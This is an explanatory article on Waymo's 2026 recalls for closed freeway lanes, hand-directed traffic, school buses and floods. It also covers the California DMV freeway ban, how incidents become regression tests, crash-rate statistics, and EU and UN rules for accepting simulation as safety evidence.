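In its first filing, on June 17, Waymo promised new operating procedures and software that would avoid construction zones and detect when the car was already inside one. According to a July 2 update, the software it installed recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. It also improves the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo added ways to identify planned closures and to give a car more remote help if it enters one. The company began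 updating the cars on June 16, resumed some freeway driving on June 25 and finished the updates on June 29.

The report doesn't describe the tests that justified resuming service after nine days. In that time, the cars could have encountered far more closures in simulation than on real roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that updated cars pass 300 real work zones without entering one. By the rule of three, their true entry rate could still be as high as 1%. If the fleet passes 2,000 work zones a month, that would mean up to 20 entries.

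### Failures after the fixes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo had taken another precaution before the last three incidents. On November 6 it updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

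California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed the corrections made after May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. The company told CBS News it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which returns its freeway service to the supervised stage. The DMV will reconsider once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

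On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company had no final remedy yet, so it again took the cars off freeways. The public accounts don't establish whether the June fix was incomplete or the autumn closures differed in a way it didn't cover.

A second recall filed that day concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision that happened after a car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6. A test in which the officer stays in view would not cover this situation, even if it included many hand signals.

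Waymo's fix for school buses is also under review. In December 2025, the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles because a car that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said every car had it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but the number of citations also depends on how many buses the cars met and whether anyone recorded their behaviour.

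### Depicting a hazard and covering it

In February, two months before the flood in San Antonio, Waymo published a simulated scene of a flooded neighbourhood to demonstrate the Waymo World Model. Public records don't show whether Waymo had simulated the situations in either spring recall, or what happened if it had, so the demonstration isn't evidence that a simulator failed to prevent the incidents. It shows that a simulator can depict a flood, but not that a test suite covers the danger floods pose to the car.

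A test of the recalled behaviour needs a road with a higher speed limit, water too deep to cross and a policy that controls the car in closed loop. It also needs an oracle that fails the car for entering the water, even slowly. The behaviour in the recall report could pass an oracle that checks only whether the car detected the flood and braked. It could also pass one that counts collisions, if the simulated water has no effect on the car.

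The speed limit changes the test considerably. At 20 mph, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 10 metres, but at 40 mph it needs 40, plus the distance it travels before the brakes take effect. A policy can pass every test on a slow residential street and still recognise deep water too late on a faster road. (The San Antonio car did detect the water, and the report doesn't say that it lacked room to stop.)

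Work-zone tests also need to combine hazards. The recall report describes software that prioritized other hazards over the closure, so a test with only cones on an empty freeway would not reproduce that conflict. Engineers would have to add another hazard, such as a slow lorry or debris in the open lane, and vary when the car first detects it.

### What Waymo's crash record does and does not measure

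Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 82% below its human benchmark, and Rivers repeats the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. In December 2025, Waymo claimed 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Its advantage has therefore at least held as the fleet has grown.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities has to account for crashes that aren't reported to police. NHTSA researchers have estimated that drivers don't report about 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries. If the benchmark fully corrects for this, removing the correction would lower it by 32%, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below the reduced benchmark. Uncertainty about unreported crashes can therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage but is unlikely to eliminate it.

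Outside analysis supports part of the record. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars. A passenger would want to know the rate, while a city also has to deal with the total. Totals alone reveal little about safety. A California State Assembly analysis gives 927 crashes reported by all autonomous-vehicle companies in 12 months, but that number can't show whether human drivers would have crashed less over the same miles.

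The more serious criticism is that a crash rate omits dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn lane incidents, so its crash count excludes them. Yet 11 entries without a collision are statistically consistent with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry. The surface-street comparison also excludes the freeway incidents. The DMV's concern about construction workers can therefore be justified even though Waymo's crash rate is low.

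These failures are also very rare per trip. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or about 2.6 million between October 1 and November 6. It had eight incidents in that period, about one for every 330,000 trips, though many of those trips never used a freeway. A test of 10,000 trips drawn at random from the same mix would have had about a 3% chance of including an incident.

### Turning a failure into a family of tests

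After an incident, engineers first rebuild the scene from the car's log and run the old software in it. If the simulated car doesn't repeat the mistake, the simulator has left out something important, and passing the simulation wouldn't show that the new software fixes it. SWE-bench applies the same check by requiring hidden tests to fail on the old code.

Next, engineers vary the conditions that might matter. For a flood, they could combine five speeds, four water depths, three light levels, three amounts of rain and two kinds of traffic behind the car, which gives 360 scenes. They also need to include shallow puddles that the car should cross, because otherwise a policy could pass every test by stopping at any wet road. They should keep some variants out of training and tuning.

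Finally, they run the new release on these scenes and on the older tests, since a fix for one hazard can worsen the response to another. For example, a rule that always prioritizes avoiding cones might steer the car into a stopped vehicle. They then add the scenes it passes to the regression suite, which every later release must also pass.

Software teams turn production failures into regression tests. They record a request that caused a failure, remove personal details, reduce it to the smallest input that still fails and store it with the correct answer. They can also replay a sample of ordinary requests through the old and new versions and inspect the differences. Recorded traffic contains a realistic mix of requests, but the old version's answers are an unreliable standard for judging the new version because some were wrong. The recordings also contain few requests for features that never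 worked, because users gave up on them.

Passing a suite built this way is good evidence that known failures have not returned, but much weaker evidence about new ones, because developers added each test only after somebody had seen the problem. Suppose a car has 50 faults, each of which causes one failure per million trips. Its developers observe ten of them, fix them and add 3,600 test scenes. The new release passes the whole suite, but its failure rate has dropped only from 50 to 40 per million trips.

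Waymo's recalls are similarly varied. By June 2026 it had issued six, and Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists collisions with gates, chains and utility poles, and problems with towed vehicles, school buses, floods and construction zones. Tests of gates would not have revealed the problem with school buses. The repeated closed-lane incidents show that developers also can't assume an old type of failure has gone. As with Good–Turing estimates, developers learn more about the remaining failures by tracking how often new kinds appear than by counting the old tests that pass.

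Waymo describes a separate onboard system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. The system doesn't require a test for each hazard, so it can catch mistakes nobody anticipated, but only if the car has correctly identified what makes the path dangerous. For example, a law against entering closed lanes won't keep the car out of a lane it has wrongly classified as open.

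### How AI-written code fares after release

Software teams have less direct evidence about failures in use than Waymo does. METR's maintainers, for example, judged patches only before release.

Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. Greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable software delivery, a measure that covers failed releases and urgent repairs. This fits the idea that teams can now produce changes faster than they can test and review them. But the answers are self-reported, teams that adopt AI may differ in other ways, and the survey didn't follow individual patches.

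A stronger study would label each change by who or what wrote it, match changes of similar size and difficulty, and record which ones the team later reversed or repaired. If teams reverse 2% of human changes and 3% of AI changes, the study would need about 3,800 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to run for months to capture security flaws and how much upkeep the changes need. Until such results exist, a pass rate on a coding benchmark is weak evidence about reliability in production. Teams therefore have good reason to release AI-written changes gradually and keep a quick way to reverse them.

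### What regulators require before virtual tests count

California controls the stages through permits. A manufacturer can't deploy driverless cars on public roads until the California DMV approves its application. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds stricter criteria for safety readiness, standards for remote staff and wider data reporting. Carrying passengers requires a separate approval. In August 2026, California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* accepted Waymo's updated safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle, three months before the DMV closed the freeways to Waymo. Regulators can therefore reverse a permit decision when evidence from the road contradicts the evidence behind it.

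The European Union sets explicit conditions for simulation. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which has applied since 2022, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It lets manufacturers use virtual tests as evidence if they can show that the whole set of simulation tools is credible. They must establish five things:

- what the tools can simulate, and where their limits lie;
- how closely the results match real data;
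- whether the data and algorithms are sound;
- what training and experience the users need;
- whether the tools suit the vehicle and its operating conditions.

Manufacturers must also document the versions and data they used and validate the tools against physical tests. A billion simulated miles would not satisfy these rules unless the manufacturer had shown the simulator was accurate for the situations in question. Even under these rules, a simulator may match every braking test on a dry track and still be wrong about deep water, because physical tests can't cover every situation.

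A UN regulation would apply similar principles more widely. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, scheduled a vote on automated driving systems for June 2026. The draft requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in use. Manufacturers must also show that their virtual tools are credible. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations have six months to object after a regulation is adopted, so adoption in June would bring this one into force around the start of 2027. Manufacturers could not obtain approval under it before then.
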